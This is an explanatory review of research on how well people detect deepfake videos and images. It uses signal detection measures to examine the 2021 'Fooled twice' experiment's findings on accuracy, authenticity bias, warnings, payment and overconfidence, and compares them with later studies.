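# Overconfidence and response bias in human deepfake detection: the "Fooled twice" experiment and later studies

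## The 2021 experiment: accuracy, warnings and payment

A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording altered or generated with AI to pass for a recording of a real person or event. Early deepfake videos mostly put one person's face onto another's body; newer systems can produce a whole scene from a written description. To test how well people detect deepfakes, researchers usually show them a mixture of fake and authentic items and ask whether each one is fake. The answers help researchers study four questions: how well people tell fakes from authentic items, which answer they favour when unsure, how accurate they think they are, and whether they are less confident when they are wrong.

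Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) reported an early experiment on these questions in *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can*. They tested people because most earlier research had focused on software. Automatic detectors existed but had not reached the general public, so people watching videos online had to rely on their own eyes and ears.

The 210 participants, most of them British, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each watched 16 clips of about ten seconds, eight fake and eight authentic, and said after each one whether it was a deepfake. They could replay a clip as often as they liked. They knew from the instructions that any clip had a 50% chance of being fake, and they had to pass a comprehension check before starting. Every clip existed in two versions, an original and a deepfake made from it. Half of the clips appeared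 as fakes in one set and the other half in a second set, and each participant saw one set, so nobody saw both versions of a clip. The people on screen were unknown to the participants, and the clips had no political content that might sway their answers. (Later authors sometimes get this wrong: Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, describe the clips as political deepfakes.)

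Sixteen clips from an unusual pool are a weak basis for a claim about deepfakes in general. Köbis and colleagues drew the clips at random from 3,000 videos collected by a project at MIT. These were among the videos that AI classifiers found hardest in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. It is unclear how much harder this made the task for people, since Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found that AI detectors tended to be right where people made confident mistakes, and vice versa.

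### Separating ability from preference

The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to ability if people favour one answer. Someone who calls every video authentic gets all the authentic ones right and all the fakes wrong, for a score of 50%, and 14 of the 210 participants did this. Signal detection theory separates two influences on yes/no judgments: the ability to tell two classes apart and the tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that each video gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. These impressions form one bell curve for authentic videos and another, higher on the scale, for fakes. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

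Two measures follow. With fakes as the signal, the hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of authentic videos that they call fake. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and a viewer with no ability has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the viewer leans toward "authentic". In their main text Köbis and colleagues name authentic videos as the signal, but they calculated with fakes in that role. The choice makes no difference to d′ and only flips the sign of c.

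In the supplement, Köbis and colleagues report that participants called 40.2% of the fakes and 24.9% of the authentic videos fake. Since z(0.402) is about −0.25 and z(0.249) about −0.68, d′ comes to 0.43. The published figure is 0.484 because Köbis and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant and averaged those, which usually gives a higher result than pooling everyone's answers first. For example, suppose two viewers both have a d′ of 1, but one is very reluctant to say "fake" (c = 1) and the other very quick to (c = −1). Their pooled rates of saying "fake" are 62% for fakes and 38% for authentic videos, which give a d′ of only 0.62.

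If a participant never answers "fake", their hit rate is zero and their d′ can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually handle this with a log-linear correction, which adds half a response to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to the number of videos of each kind. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) used it for this reason in *Sure Enough to Share?*, a study of AI-generated clips of everyday scenes. Even with the correction, any one participant's d′ is a rough estimate when each person sees only eight fakes and eight authentic clips, as in the 2021 experiment.

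### How accurate the participants were

Köbis and colleagues found that participants judged 57.6% of the videos correctly on average, or a little over 9 of 16, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The difference is small but statistically significant (t = 9.5 with 210 participants). A viewer with a d′ of 0.484 and no preference for either answer would do slightly better, at 59.6%.

Accuracy varied widely between clips. Participants did significantly better than chance on only 5 of the 16. This is partly because each clip drew only 210 judgments, which leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so 55% accuracy on a clip would not be significantly better than chance. But the main reason is that accuracy on most clips was close to chance. People were right between 68% and 78% of the time on four clips, and averaged 52% on the other twelve.

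The split is sharper in the published rates for each version of each clip. People called the fake versions of the four easy clips fake about 67% of the time and the authentic versions 19% of the time, a d′ of about 1.3. For the other twelve clips, the rates were 31% and 27%, a d′ of about 0.1. Sorting clips by how well people did on them exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because chance affects which clips score highest, but chance alone does not produce a gap this large.

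The claim that people "cannot detect" deepfakes is wrong for the average score but nearly right for three quarters of the clips. Köbis and colleagues write more carefully in their summary that people "cannot reliably detect deepfakes". Plausibly, a few of the fakes had a visible flaw that many people noticed, and the rest offered almost no clues. The average would then depend heavily on which clips were chosen. The overall score would have been about 63% if eight of the 16 clips had been as easy as those four, and about 52% if none had been.

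### Later estimates

The wider literature seems to agree with the 2021 figure. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It estimated accuracy at 57.3% for video (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 66.6%) and 55.5% for video, images, audio and text together (48.9% to 62.1%). Both intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues concluded that detection was not significantly above chance. The preprint's title, *As good as chance*, is a stronger claim than the data support, because the video interval is compatible with both guessing and fairly good detection. With so many participants, the interval's width must come mostly from disagreement between studies.

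The near-match between 57.3% and 57.6% may also be a coincidence. Diel and colleagues describe their percentages as "detection rates (sensitivity)", which normally means the share of fakes that people catch. In the 2021 experiment, that share was 40.2%. Diel and colleagues also pooled odds ratios and converted them into detection rates of 39% overall and 40% for video, which are much closer to the 2021 hit rate.

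In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 51 experiments on still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. They estimated accuracy at 56.1%, close to the figure in the earlier synthesis, but concluded that it was above chance. They too found large differences between studies.

For video, *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest check on the 2021 result. It showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips, half of them fake, from the same Deepfake Detection Challenge, without selecting for difficulty. Accuracy was 63%. Given one fake and one authentic clip at random, a typical student would have rated the authentic one as more real about 67% of the time. This suggests that the 2021 clips were somewhat harder to judge than the dataset as a whole. The comparison is imperfect, though,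 because the 2026 study used only well-lit clips of one person facing the camera, which may have made flaws easier to see.

Other recent studies use video that AI has generated from scratch. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 clips and found 60% accuracy overall. Participants recognised 79% of clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a text description. Xue and colleagues, with 973 participants and clips from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney, found 62.5% accuracy and an average d′ of 0.66. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested people on silent five-second clips of one person speaking, which they made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026.

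The table lists the studies that report separate rates for fake and authentic clips, with d′ calculated from each study's pooled rates.

| Study | Source of the fakes | Fakes called fake | Authentic clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Altered faces, hard for AI classifiers | 40.2% | 24.9% | 0.43 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Same challenge, not selected for difficulty | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
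| Sarfraz and colleagues | Three ways of generating or extending video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven generators from 2025 and 2026 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |

The viewers in the last row called 52.6% of the generated videos fake but only 24% of the real ones, and their d′ is higher than the one from 2021. Shykula and colleagues subtitled their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore" because they consider 52.6% near chance, but chance is 50% only for someone who says "fake" half the time. Shykula and colleagues do have good evidence that the new generators make detection harder. On two other collections, built mostly around altered faces, people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and did about equally well on real videos.

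Some studies find much better performance. Postiglione and colleagues measured 74.3% accuracy on a standard collection of face manipulations and 78.4% on home recordings in which they had swapped faces with publicly available tools. Participants in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* identified between 72% and 87% of the fakes, depending on how the fakes were made. Those videos had sound, and familiarity with the speakers may have helped. These figures put the 2021 result at the low end for altered faces, but they don't show that people have become better at detecting deepfakes. They make it hard to defend any single percentage as the human ability to detect deepfakes, and they are evidence against the idea that people have no such ability.

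### The warning and the payment

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people would do better with more motivation. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group of 74 got no extra encouragement. A second group of 64 first read a passage by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron on the harm that deepfakes can do, and had to answer a question about it correctly. The remaining 72 could earn a £3 bonus if one of their 16 answers, picked at random at the end, was right. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that both measures would raise accuracy.

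Neither the warning nor the payment detectably improved accuracy. Mean scores out of 16 were 9.11 in the control group, 9.34 after the warning and 9.24 with payment, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76). Mean sensitivity (d′) was also similar across the three groups, at 0.44, 0.51 and 0.50 respectively.

The experiment makes a large benefit from the warning or payment very unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. With 210 people in three groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about f = 0.22, where f is the spread between group means divided by the spread among individuals. Given how much individual scores varied, that is a difference of five or six percentage points, or just under one more correct answer in 16. More directly, the regressions by Köbis and colleagues estimate the effect of the warning at 1.5 points, with a standard error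 of 2.0, and that of payment at 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95% intervals therefore run from roughly −2 to +5 points for the warning and from −3 to +5 for payment. A benefit of three or four points would fit the data, and it would not be trivial, because participants beat chance by less than eight points.

Köbis and colleagues concluded from the null results that people fail to detect deepfakes because they lack the ability, not the motivation. Their evidence is that participants in all groups reported high motivation, with means of 6.19 in the control group, 6.09 after the warning and 6.25 with payment on a scale from 1 to 7. This supports a limited version of the claim, because people who said they were highly motivated still did badly. (They gave the rating after the task, and paid participants had some reason to present themselves as diligent.) But it also means that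 neither the warning nor the payment changed motivation as intended, so the experiment cannot show what more motivation would do. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect and suggest repeating the test on people whose motivation varies more.

The payment was also a weak incentive. Everyone received £2.50 for taking part, and someone tossing a coin could expect to earn half of the £3 bonus, or £1.50. Ten extra percentage points of accuracy added only 30 pence on average, and knowing the answer for one clip instead of guessing added about 9 pence.

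The warning passage could make deepfakes seem more important, but it could not alert participants to their presence, because all three groups already knew that half the clips were fake. Online, that alert may be the main benefit of a warning. It did not help much in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, where viewers saw five videos, one of them a deepfake. After a warning, only 21.6% picked out the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random, and many suspected real videos instead.

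Two other results from the 2021 data bear on whether effort improves detection. Participants who replayed clips more often were not reliably more accurate, as would be expected if further viewing revealed little. But each extra point of self-reported motivation was associated with 1.4 more percentage points of accuracy, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither replaying nor self-reported motivation was randomly assigned, so these results cannot establish whether effort improves accuracy.

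Later experiments have not settled whether payment improves deepfake detection either. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants could earn a bonus of half their fee by scoring in the top 50%, and they saw a reminder of this with every image. Everyone received the offer, so there is no group without it for comparison. An experiment by Lu and Schneider, described by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, did vary payment, but the task was to spot misinformation, not deepfakes. High rewards alone made people worse at the task, apparently by distracting them. When participants also received an AI-generated analysis, high rewards were associated with better performance.

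That pattern would make sense if people lack usable information more than motivation. Diel and colleagues found 65.1% accuracy (interval 55.2% to 74.5%) when experimenters gave participants training with feedback, help from AI, or versions of deepfakes with exaggerated flaws. The comparable figure for still faces in Stockner and colleagues' analysis is 62.2%. However, Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed such interventions in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and judged the results mixed. "Inability" is probably a fair word for how untrained viewers performed on those sixteen clips in 2021, provided it does not imply that they could not improve.

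## The tendency to call videos, faces and voices real

On average, participants in the 2021 experiment missed about five of the eight fakes and called two of the eight authentic clips fake. Köbis and colleagues report that participants answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, although they knew that half the clips were authentic. The mean criterion (c) was 0.518, where a positive value means a lean toward "authentic". The 14 people who answered "authentic" for every clip account for little of this lean, since the other 196 still chose it about 65% of the time.

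The pattern is visible in individual clips. Most viewers gave the right answer for each of the 16 authentic versions, but most also took 12 of the 16 fakes to be authentic. On the whole, people still called the originals authentic more often than those fakes, so the result does not mean that the fakes looked more real.

Signal detection theory can label this tendency either "conservative" or "liberal", depending on which items count as the signal. A conservative observer is slow to report the signal, and a liberal one is quick to report it. A person who leans toward "authentic" is therefore conservative if fakes are the signal, but liberal if authentic videos are. Köbis and colleagues treated fakes as the signal, so they call their participants "very conservative". The term "authenticity bias" avoids this ambiguity because it simply means answering "authentic" more often than the share of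 authentic items warrants.

The bias lowered participants' accuracy by only about two percentage points, compared with the 59.6% that an unbiased viewer of the same sensitivity would score. (This figure is Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point.) An unbiased viewer would catch 59.6% of the fakes instead of 40.2%, but would also call 40.4% of the authentic videos fake instead of 24.9%, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The bias therefore affected the kind of mistakes people made much more than the number.

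### Why people might lean toward "authentic"

Köbis and colleagues attribute the bias to a "seeing is believing" heuristic. They argue that people trust video more than words because it resembles the world more closely, and assume it is real until they find clear evidence of tampering. This explanation fits the results but mostly restates them, because needing clear evidence before answering "fake" is the same as having a high threshold for that answer. A better test would be whether the bias is stronger for video than for text, but the 2021 experiment used only video.

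A similar idea comes from research on lying. The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Xue and colleagues relate this to the tendency to call recordings real, though judging whether a statement is honest differs from judging where a recording came from. The theory does not fit the 2021 experiment well, because participants knew that half the videos were fake, which should have made them suspicious.

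A third possibility is habit. Most videos that people see outside an experiment are authentic, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that participants may have struggled to adjust to a set in which half were fake. Signal detection theory allows a rough check on this. A viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should put the threshold where a video is equally likely to be fake or authentic, taking into account how common each kind is. If the bell curves for fake and authentic videos are equally wide, that point is

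c = ln[P(authentic)/P(fake)] / d′

When half the videos are fake, the best c is zero. The best c rises as fakes become rarer, and faster for viewers who are poor at telling fakes from real videos. These viewers should rely more on the base rate (the share of videos that are fake) because their own impressions are less informative.

With the 2021 figures, the observed c would be optimal if about 44% of the videos were fake. If participants had behaved as though only 10% were fake, the best c would have been about 4.5, and they would have caught roughly one fake in 100,000. The observed tendency to answer "real" is therefore far weaker than everyday experience would justify. This calculation is not in the paper by Köbis and colleagues, and it assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious and that the curves are equally wide.

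The result shows that most participants did not fully carry over their everyday habits, but they may have done so partly, adjusting their expectations only most of the way to the 50% in the instructions. The 14 who always answered "authentic" did behave as a viewer with everyday expectations should.

Participants may also have leaned toward "real" because they considered a false accusation worse than a missed fake. The observed c would fit someone who accepted the 50% figure and considered a false accusation about 1.3 times as bad. But participants who could earn a bonus lost the same amount of money for either mistake, and Köbis and colleagues report a mean c of 0.53 for them, close to the 0.56 in the control group. The bonus was small, so this is only modest evidence against the explanation.

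The assumption of equally wide curves is more doubtful, because four of the fakes were much easier to spot than the other twelve. The results for individual clips suggest that roughly a quarter of the fakes had a d′ of about 1.3 and the rest about 0.1. With those values, a viewer who knew that half the videos were fake and set the best possible threshold would answer "authentic" about 63% of the time. An obvious flaw is good evidence of a fake, but when there isn't one, "authentic" is slightly more likely to be right. The 63% is only illustrative, but much of the tendency to answer "authentic" could be a sensible response to fakes of very uneven quality rather than a special trust in video.

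### How common the bias is in video studies

Most later video studies also find that people lean toward answering "authentic", though usually less strongly. The table shows c calculated from each study's pooled rates, which gives 0.46 for the 2021 experiment instead of the published average of 0.518. Two rows come from *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) and cover people's first judgments of each set of videos.

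| Study | Source of the fakes | c |
|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Deepfake Detection Challenge, hard for AI classifiers | 0.46 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Deepfake Detection Challenge, not selected for difficulty | 0.34 |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Deepfake Detection Challenge, frontal faces | 0.34 |
| Hashmi and colleagues | FakeAVCeleb, with altered faces, voices or both | 0.33 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven generators from 2025 and 2026 | 0.32 |
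| Sarfraz and colleagues | Three ways of generating or extending video | 0.09 |

A similar asymmetry appears in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), where 20 reviewers could also answer "uncertain". They correctly labelled 71.9% of the real crisis videos but only 60.3% of the generated ones. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), which used videos of well-known people, participants also identified real videos more reliably than deepfakes.

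Sarfraz and colleagues' participants recognised real clips somewhat more often than AI-generated ones, so on average they leaned slightly toward "real", the smallest lean in the table. Sarfraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic. That conclusion does fit the results for natural scenery, since viewers called about 52% of the real environmental clips AI-generated. Xue and colleagues found almost no lean in either direction (c = 0.024).

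### Whether feedback removes it

If the bias comes from a poor sense of how common fakes are, telling people the right answers should reduce it. Hashmi and colleagues recruited 110 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and showed them 40 videos with sound from the FakeAVCeleb collection, half of them fake. After each judgment, participants learned whether the video was real or fake. They judged the same videos again in a new order, then repeated the whole procedure with 40 videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

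Accuracy rose on the second viewing, from 63.3% to 68.0% for the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% for the second. Nearly all of the improvement came from people missing fewer fakes, with the share missed falling from 49.0% to 38.8% and from 53.4% to 38.6%. The false alarm rate barely changed, moving from 24.5% to 25.2% and from 27.6% to 25.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

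Hashmi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people became better at distinguishing the videos or just more willing to answer "fake". Their published rates suggest that both happened. Pooled d′ rose from 0.72 to 0.95 for FakeAVCeleb and from 0.51 to 0.96 for the other collection, while c fell from about 0.33 to 0.19 in both. Greater willingness to answer "fake" could not by itself explain the result, because it would also have raised false alarms. Without any gain in d′, participants would have had to call about 33% of the authentic videos fake to catch as many FakeAVCeleb fakes as they did on the second viewing.

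But the higher d′ may reflect memory of the answers. Participants had already learned the answer for every video, and no comparison group saw the videos again without feedback or saw new ones. Their memory was clearly far from perfect, since 18% of the initially correct answers for FakeAVCeleb became wrong the second time. Remembering the answers should have reduced both missed fakes and false alarms, although people had about twice as many missed fakes to correct.

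By the time participants reached the Deepfake Detection Challenge videos, they had made 80 judgments with feedback and their c had fallen to 0.19. On the new videos it rose back to 0.34, about where it had started, and their accuracy was no better than on their first viewing of FakeAVCeleb. The comparison is imperfect because the collections differ, but it suggests that people learned about particular videos and did not become generally more willing to answer "fake".

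### Portraits without the bias

Still images provide the clearest contrast with the 2021 result. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked people online to label portraits "REAL" or "AI". They took 70 photographs from a public collection and made two AI versions of each in July 2025, one with ChatGPT-4o and one with Google's Imagen 3. Each system processed the photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and generated a new portrait from that prompt. Participants judged ten real and ten generated portraits, one at a time with no time limit, and never saw two versions of the same face in the main task.

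The figures for bias come from a later analysis of the same data by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. The analysis covers 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69, who took part between August 2025 and February 2026. (The original report gives a total of 1,664 and an end date in January; the exact cause of the difference is unresolved.) Participants were right 85% of the time, with similar accuracy for real photographs (85.7%) and generated portraits (84.7%). Mean response bias (c) was close to zero in every age group.

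The lack of bias in the portrait study can't be explained by the task being easy, because older participants made many mistakes and still split them about evenly between calling real portraits generated and calling generated ones real. Accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties, and mean d′ fell from 2.33 to 0.87. The oldest group, with 79 people, was only a little better at telling real from generated than the viewers in Shykula and colleagues' video study, who leaned toward "authentic".

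Several other differences might explain it. Before the main task, participants practised on two real and two generated portraits and learned whether each answer was right. This showed them what generated portraits looked like and may have led them to expect equal numbers of each kind. Yet Hashmi and colleagues' participants had far more feedback and still tended to call new videos "authentic", so four practice portraits seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

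The participants also chose to take part, having found the task through online communities and shared links. They received a score and a playful title instead of money, and 78% were under 40. People who enjoy a game about spotting AI may be unusually ready to suspect it. However, Xue and colleagues found almost no bias in a sample recruited to resemble the US population, and those participants got no feedback until the end. It therefore seems that the bias can disappear without practice or self-selection.

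The type of material and the date may matter more. Both studies used entirely generated content and collected data in late 2025, when AI images and videos were already familiar, whereas the 2021 fakes were real videos with altered faces. Shykula and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because their viewers leaned toward "authentic" even with recent, entirely generated clips. The bias can also occur with generated portraits. Kim and Kim cite earlier work on "AI hyperrealism", in which people judged some generated faces to be human more often than they did real faces. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

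The portrait data also show that bias can substantially lower a skilled judge's accuracy. Kim and colleagues gave the same images to 19 AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the main test, Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait and had a d′ of 3.41, much higher than that of people in their twenties. But it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated, which gave it a c of −0.97. Its accuracy was 88.6%, nearly the same as that of people in their twenties. With the same d′ and no bias, its accuracy would be about 96%.

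### Unwarned viewers and doubt about real videos

Participants in these detection studies know they are looking for fakes. People watching videos online usually get no such prompt, and they may notice much less. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested this with clips of the actor Tom Cruise, shown to two groups of British participants who received no warning. One group saw five authentic clips. The other saw four of these and a high-quality deepfake by a visual effects artist. Afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary.

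The deepfake made no detectable difference to how often people reported oddities, and the estimate is precise enough to make an increase of more than about six percentage points unlikely. Younger people and those who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often whether or not they had seen the fake, so they were more suspicious but no better at detecting it.

Viewers can notice a cruder fake without being warned. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 Americans one of four versions of an educational video and only afterwards asked whether it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes, compared with 42% for only the face, 32% for only the voice, and 14% for the original recording. The question may have prompted some suspicion. Even so, these results and the Cruise experiment together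 suggest that whether unwarned viewers notice a fake depends heavily on its quality.

Only 47% of viewers said that the original recording was unaltered, and 39% said that they did not know. If a study offered only two answers, some of these unsure viewers would presumably choose "authentic". An authenticity bias may therefore partly reflect how people answer when they are unsure, and not necessarily a firm belief in what they see.

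Widespread knowledge of deepfakes could instead make people more likely to call recordings fake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Köbis and colleagues extended this idea to predict that people who know about deepfakes may become too suspicious and overestimate how common they are. They contrasted this prediction with "seeing is believing", and participants' strong tendency to answer "authentic" favoured the latter.

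That comparison cannot show whether warnings increase doubt, because a warning could make people more suspicious and they might still lean toward answering "authentic". In the 2021 experiment, participants who read about the dangers of deepfakes answered "fake" 3.5 percentage points more often than the control group, with a standard error of 3.3. The data are compatible with no effect or with an increase of up to about ten points. Because every group expected fakes, the experiment could not test what happens when people first learn that deepfakes exist.

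In the Cruise experiment, the researchers told a third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Of these participants, 45% picked more than one clip, so they wrongly labelled at least one authentic video as fake. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made people doubt real videos. But the wording "at least one" encouraged people to pick several, and no unwarned group had to pick out fakes, so there is no baseline. Survey experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow provide better evidence. In these, general warnings about deepfakes made people disbelieve the accompanying videos, whether real or fake.

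Even when people have an authenticity bias, harmful false accusations that a video is fake can still be common. If the 2021 participants judged a set of videos in the same way, and only 1% were fake, about 98% of the videos they called fake would be authentic.

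## How far people overestimate their accuracy

People are overconfident when their average stated confidence is higher than their actual accuracy, and well calibrated when the two match. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 20 answers is well calibrated if 16 of them are right, and overconfident if only 12 are. A low score alone does not show overconfidence, because people can be bad at detecting deepfakes and know it.

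Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separated three things that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is when people believe they got more answers right than they did. Overplacement is when they rank themselves higher among other people than their scores warrant. Overprecision is when they are more certain of their judgments than their accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy's example of overprecision is people who are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-item quiz, when 20% of them scored above 5.

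The three kinds of overconfidence do not always occur together. According to *The trouble with overconfidence*, people overestimate their scores on difficult tasks but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose that everyone expects to score 10 on a 16-item test, but the test is harder than expected and they all score 8. A test-taker notices only some of the extra difficulty and estimates their own score at 9. Knowing even less about the others, they guess that the others got 9.5. They have overestimated their score and ranked themselves too low.

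### Two measures in the 2021 experiment

Köbis and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. After each clip, participants rated the probability that their answer was right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. After the last clip, they estimated how many of the 16 they had judged correctly, and earned 50 pence if they were within one of the true number. They did not know about this question in advance, so they could not plan for it by guessing at random on every clip and then answering "eight".

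Confidence ratings averaged 77.7%, while accuracy was 57.6%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Confidence roughly matched accuracy on only three clips. These must have been among the four easy ones, because accuracy on the other twelve never exceeded 58%.

Participants' final estimates were much closer to the truth. The published counts of individual errors show that participants overestimated their scores by an average of 0.66 correct answers, or about four percentage points (95% interval, one to seven). They thought they had judged about 9.9 clips correctly, or 62%, when the true average was 9.2.

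This overestimate is statistically significant (t = 2.621 with 210 participants) but small. Its standardised size, t divided by the square root of the number of participants, is d = 0.18, so the average error was less than a fifth of the standard deviation of individual errors. Of the 210 participants, 106 overestimated their score, 82 underestimated it and 22 got it exactly right.

The same people therefore gave two inconsistent answers. Someone who is 77.7% sure of each of 16 judgments should expect to get 12.4 right, not 9.9.

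The ratings are the more doubtful of the two because their scale starts at 50. That minimum is logical for a question with two answers, since anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one, but it means that a person who is guessing can only err upward. For example, someone guessing on every clip might overestimate their chance of being right by 20 points half the time and underestimate it by 20 points the other half. On a scale from 0 to 100, they would answer 70 and 30 equally often, for a correct average of 50. On the 2021 scale, the 30s become 50s and the average rises to 60, so errors that would have cancelled out look like ten points of overconfidence. The problem was probably serious in this experiment, because participants were close to guessing on twelve of the 16 clips.

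The middle of the scale may also have attracted answers. People who are unsure how confident they are often choose a number near the middle, which here was 75, close to the average that Köbis and colleagues found. Someone who guessed on every video and always rated their confidence at 75 would appear 25 points overconfident.

These problems probably don't account for the whole gap. Participants could choose 50, yet the average rating was above 73% for every clip, including those on which people did no better than chance. The ratings are reasonable evidence that people were too sure of individual answers, but the 20-point figure is probably too high.

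### Whether payment makes people more realistic

Unlike with the ratings, participants could also earn money for an accurate final estimate. An earlier study by Köbis and Mossink suggests that such payment could matter. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), judges who tried to tell human poems from poems by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, were right about 50% of the time and were overconfident on average. Köbis and colleagues add that the overconfidence disappeared when participants could earn money by judging their own performance correctly.

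Some overestimation remained with video despite the payment. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that overconfidence might be especially strong for video, because people take in moving images more easily than text. They call the evidence for inflated beliefs "remarkably robust" because overestimation appeared on both measures. That description fits the direction of the error, but not its size, which was about five times as large on one measure as on the other.

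The experiment can't show how much of that difference came from the payment, because the final question also asked for a count instead of a probability and came after participants had seen all the clips. Asking some participants for the same count without paying them would isolate the effect of the payment. The bonus was only 50 pence, so a larger one might have removed the remaining overestimate.

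### A later study with almost no average overestimation

Xue and colleagues measured all three forms of overconfidence in November 2025. Each of their 973 American participants watched 18 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, from a pool of 21 matched pairs. Both clips in a pair showed the same kind of scene, such as someone preparing food or a hurricane seen through a windscreen. Before the first clip, participants estimated how many of the 18 they would identify correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they rated their confidence in their answer from 0% to 100%.

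On average, participants expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95% interval, from roughly −2 to +1 points, rules out an average overestimate of more than about 1 point. Mean certainty was 63.7%, which is 1.2 points above accuracy, but this difference is not significant either (p = 0.062).

Xue and colleagues' participants placed themselves at the 63rd percentile on average, 12.8 points above their actual position in the group. Moore and Healy found that people tend to rank themselves too low on difficult tasks, and this task seems to have been difficult, since the score was 62.5% and guessing gives 50%. But participants ranked themselves before they had seen any clips, so they could not yet know how hard the task would be.

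Some of the overplacement may come from how it was measured. The question asked people to compare themselves with American adults, but Xue and colleagues checked the answers against the other participants. The participants take online studies for pay, and 54% had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. If they were better than the average American adult at spotting AI videos, a rank above 50 would be partly correct. But to explain the whole 12.8 points, American adults would have to score about six percentage points lower than this sample (assuming that scores vary equally in both groups). That seems a lot, so at least some of the overplacement is probably real.

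### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares the two experiments.

| | Köbis and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 57.6% | 62.5% |
| Estimated share correct | 62% | 61.9% |
| When people made the estimate | After the task, for a bonus | Before the task |
| Mean confidence in each answer | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Confidence scale | 50 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

Participants in the two studies estimated almost exactly the same share of correct answers. Only the 2021 participants overestimated themselves, because they did worse. The simplest explanation is that the 2021 clips were harder to judge, since they came from a pool that was unusually difficult for AI classifiers. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people overestimate their scores more on hard tasks. The similar estimates give no sign that people became more modest between 2021 and 2025, even though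 AI-generated video had become far more familiar.

The close match between expected and actual accuracy in the later study may be partly luck. Participants made their estimates in advance, so harder clips would have lowered their accuracy without changing their estimates. Xue and colleagues removed clips that looked obviously artificial and used a pilot test to exclude any that were extremely easy or hard. A different selection could have led the same people to overestimate or underestimate their accuracy.

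The gap in certainty has a different explanation. Xue and colleagues asked, "how confident are you about your judgment?", which is not quite a question about the probability of being right. Some people may use 0% to mean that they are guessing, although a guess has a 50% chance of being correct. One participant's certainty averaged 1% over the 18 clips. If that were a probability, they would have thought nearly all their answers were wrong and should have given the opposite ones.

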